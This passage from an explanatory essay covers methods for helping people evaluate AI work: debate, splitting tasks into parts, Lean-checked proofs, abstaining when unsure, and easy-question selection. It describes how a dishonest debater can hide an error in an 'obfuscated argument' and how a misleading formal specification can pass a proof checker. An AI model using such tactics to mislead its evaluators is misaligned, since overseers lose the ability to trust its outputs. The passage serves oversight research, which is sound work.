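However, the critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but also left less room to explain a difficult fault. Human judges might need more explanation if the method is new to them.

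Evaluators can also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but this is becoming less dependable, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Splitting a task into familiar parts

An evaluator who can't judge a whole task may still be able to judge its parts. The AI system breaks a question into smaller ones whose answers would settle it, and keeps dividing those until a person can judge each one.

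When an accountant has to check a tax bill that depends on foreign law, the system could separate the arithmetic, the choice of invoices and the legal rules. The accountant can check the first two as usual and ask a specialist in that country's law a short question about the third. Splitting the task this way lets the accountant do most of the work without experience of foreign law and shows where that experience is still needed.

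A judge's small errors add up when an argument has many steps. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people debated physics problems by splitting them into parts. In two honest arguments, the debaters had worked out about 30 steps, which was less than half of the total. If a judge is right about each step 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 30 steps right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. For 60 steps it is about 55 per cent.

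Barnes and Christiano also found that a dishonest debater could hide a mistake in a long argument so well that neither side knew where it was. They call this an *obfuscated argument*. One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it is the product of smaller primes without knowing those primes. A dishonest debater chooses a large number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't say which without finding a factor.

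Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks five at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise, the bad argument passes the check just as a good one would. The honest debater can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater can also say about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano constructed such arguments for all the physics questions they studied, so the problem affects debate as well as task splitting.

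Another difficulty is that experts often know things from experience that they can't break down into steps. The nurses who recognised infections in newborn babies could not at first say how. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90 per cent sure of many more answers than they could prove to a layperson step by step. An AI system may have similar knowledge from its training data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that even when a system's calculation is short, the version a person could judge may be too long to write out.

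### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can check each step of a proof so the evaluator doesn't have to. Lean, a programming language for proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already checked. It therefore catches errors that a reader might miss because they were tired or had never seen the method.

AI systems now use Lean to check proofs of major results. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof that Lean had checked, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published a separate refutation, found by one of its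 models, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Because Lean had checked the proof, readers could accept the result without knowing the new method. The simpler proofs then made it easier to understand why the result is true.

A person still has to decide whether the formal statement means what they wanted to prove. For example, any statement about how fast a computer can solve a problem needs a definition of running time. If the definition counted every call to another program as a single step, an algorithm could do a vast amount of work in one call and have it count as one step. Lean might then accept a valid proof of a statement that is of no interest.

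Software has the same problem. Suppose a shop wants proof that its program never sells more items than it has in stock, and the formal statement says that stock minus sales is never below zero. Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and the statement is true even of a program that sells five items from a stock of three. Someone who regularly writes such statements would probably notice this. An evaluator who is new to Lean would see a sensible statement that the computer had accepted, and might become very confident for the wrong reason.

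The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so evaluators have far less to judge. But proof checking works only for claims that someone can state exactly. No one has a formal definition of an exciting research idea, and a proof that a robot will keep hold of a cup is only as good as its assumptions about how slippery the cup is.

### Letting evaluators leave questions unanswered

If no help is good enough, an evaluator can say "I cannot tell". Suppose that a right label is worth 1 to the agent's training and a wrong one costs c. A label that is right with probability p is then worth

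p − c(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a wrong label does three times as much harm as a right one does good, evaluators should answer only when they are more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

Khan and colleagues tested a similar rule by discarding verdicts with a stated confidence below 75 per cent. This kept 65 per cent of the questions, and the judges were right on 94 per cent of them. Since the judges were right on 88 per cent overall, they must have been right on about 77 per cent of the discarded questions. The discarded verdicts might still have been useful for training if the wrong ones did little harm.

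The same approach leaves far fewer verdicts on unfamiliar subjects. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 85 per cent confidence, accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent, but only 28 per cent of the verdicts remained. The rest were right about 56 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Discarding them loses little information, but it leaves the agent without labels for most of the questions.

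Saying "I cannot tell" also requires people to notice when they can't. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who missed a hidden defect were confident in the program. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges were right only 88 per cent of the time when they were at least 95 per cent sure.

A trainer can instead choose questions that people are likely to find easy. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) presents such a method for robots that learn by asking people which of several movements they prefer. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), explains that the robot weighs how much it would learn from a correct answer against the person's ability to answer confidently. In terms of information, this means

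value of a question = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty when answering.

Both are measured in bits. If the robot gives two answers equal probability, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the person has a definite preference, their uncertainty is 0 and the question is worth the full bit. If they would choose the better movement only 90 per cent of the time, their uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the question is worth 0.53. If they can't tell the movements apart and would pick at random, the question is worth nothing.

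The robot has to estimate the person's uncertainty without knowing what they have experienced. It may judge two movements easy to compare because they look very different, even though the person has no idea what either would lead to. Someone who wrongly expects a wet cup to stay in the gripper would also answer confidently, and the robot would count the question as a good one.

Choosing easy questions conflicts with requests based on novelty and questions about imagined behaviour, which deliberately seek out cases the robot knows little about. A robot that avoids hard questions gets more reliable answers, but it may still end up in the situations it never asked about. The trainer could send those cases to a specialist, or give the evaluators varied practice like the pilots' and ask them again. Otherwise the robot will act on what it learned from easier cases, without anyone having checked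 whether it applies.
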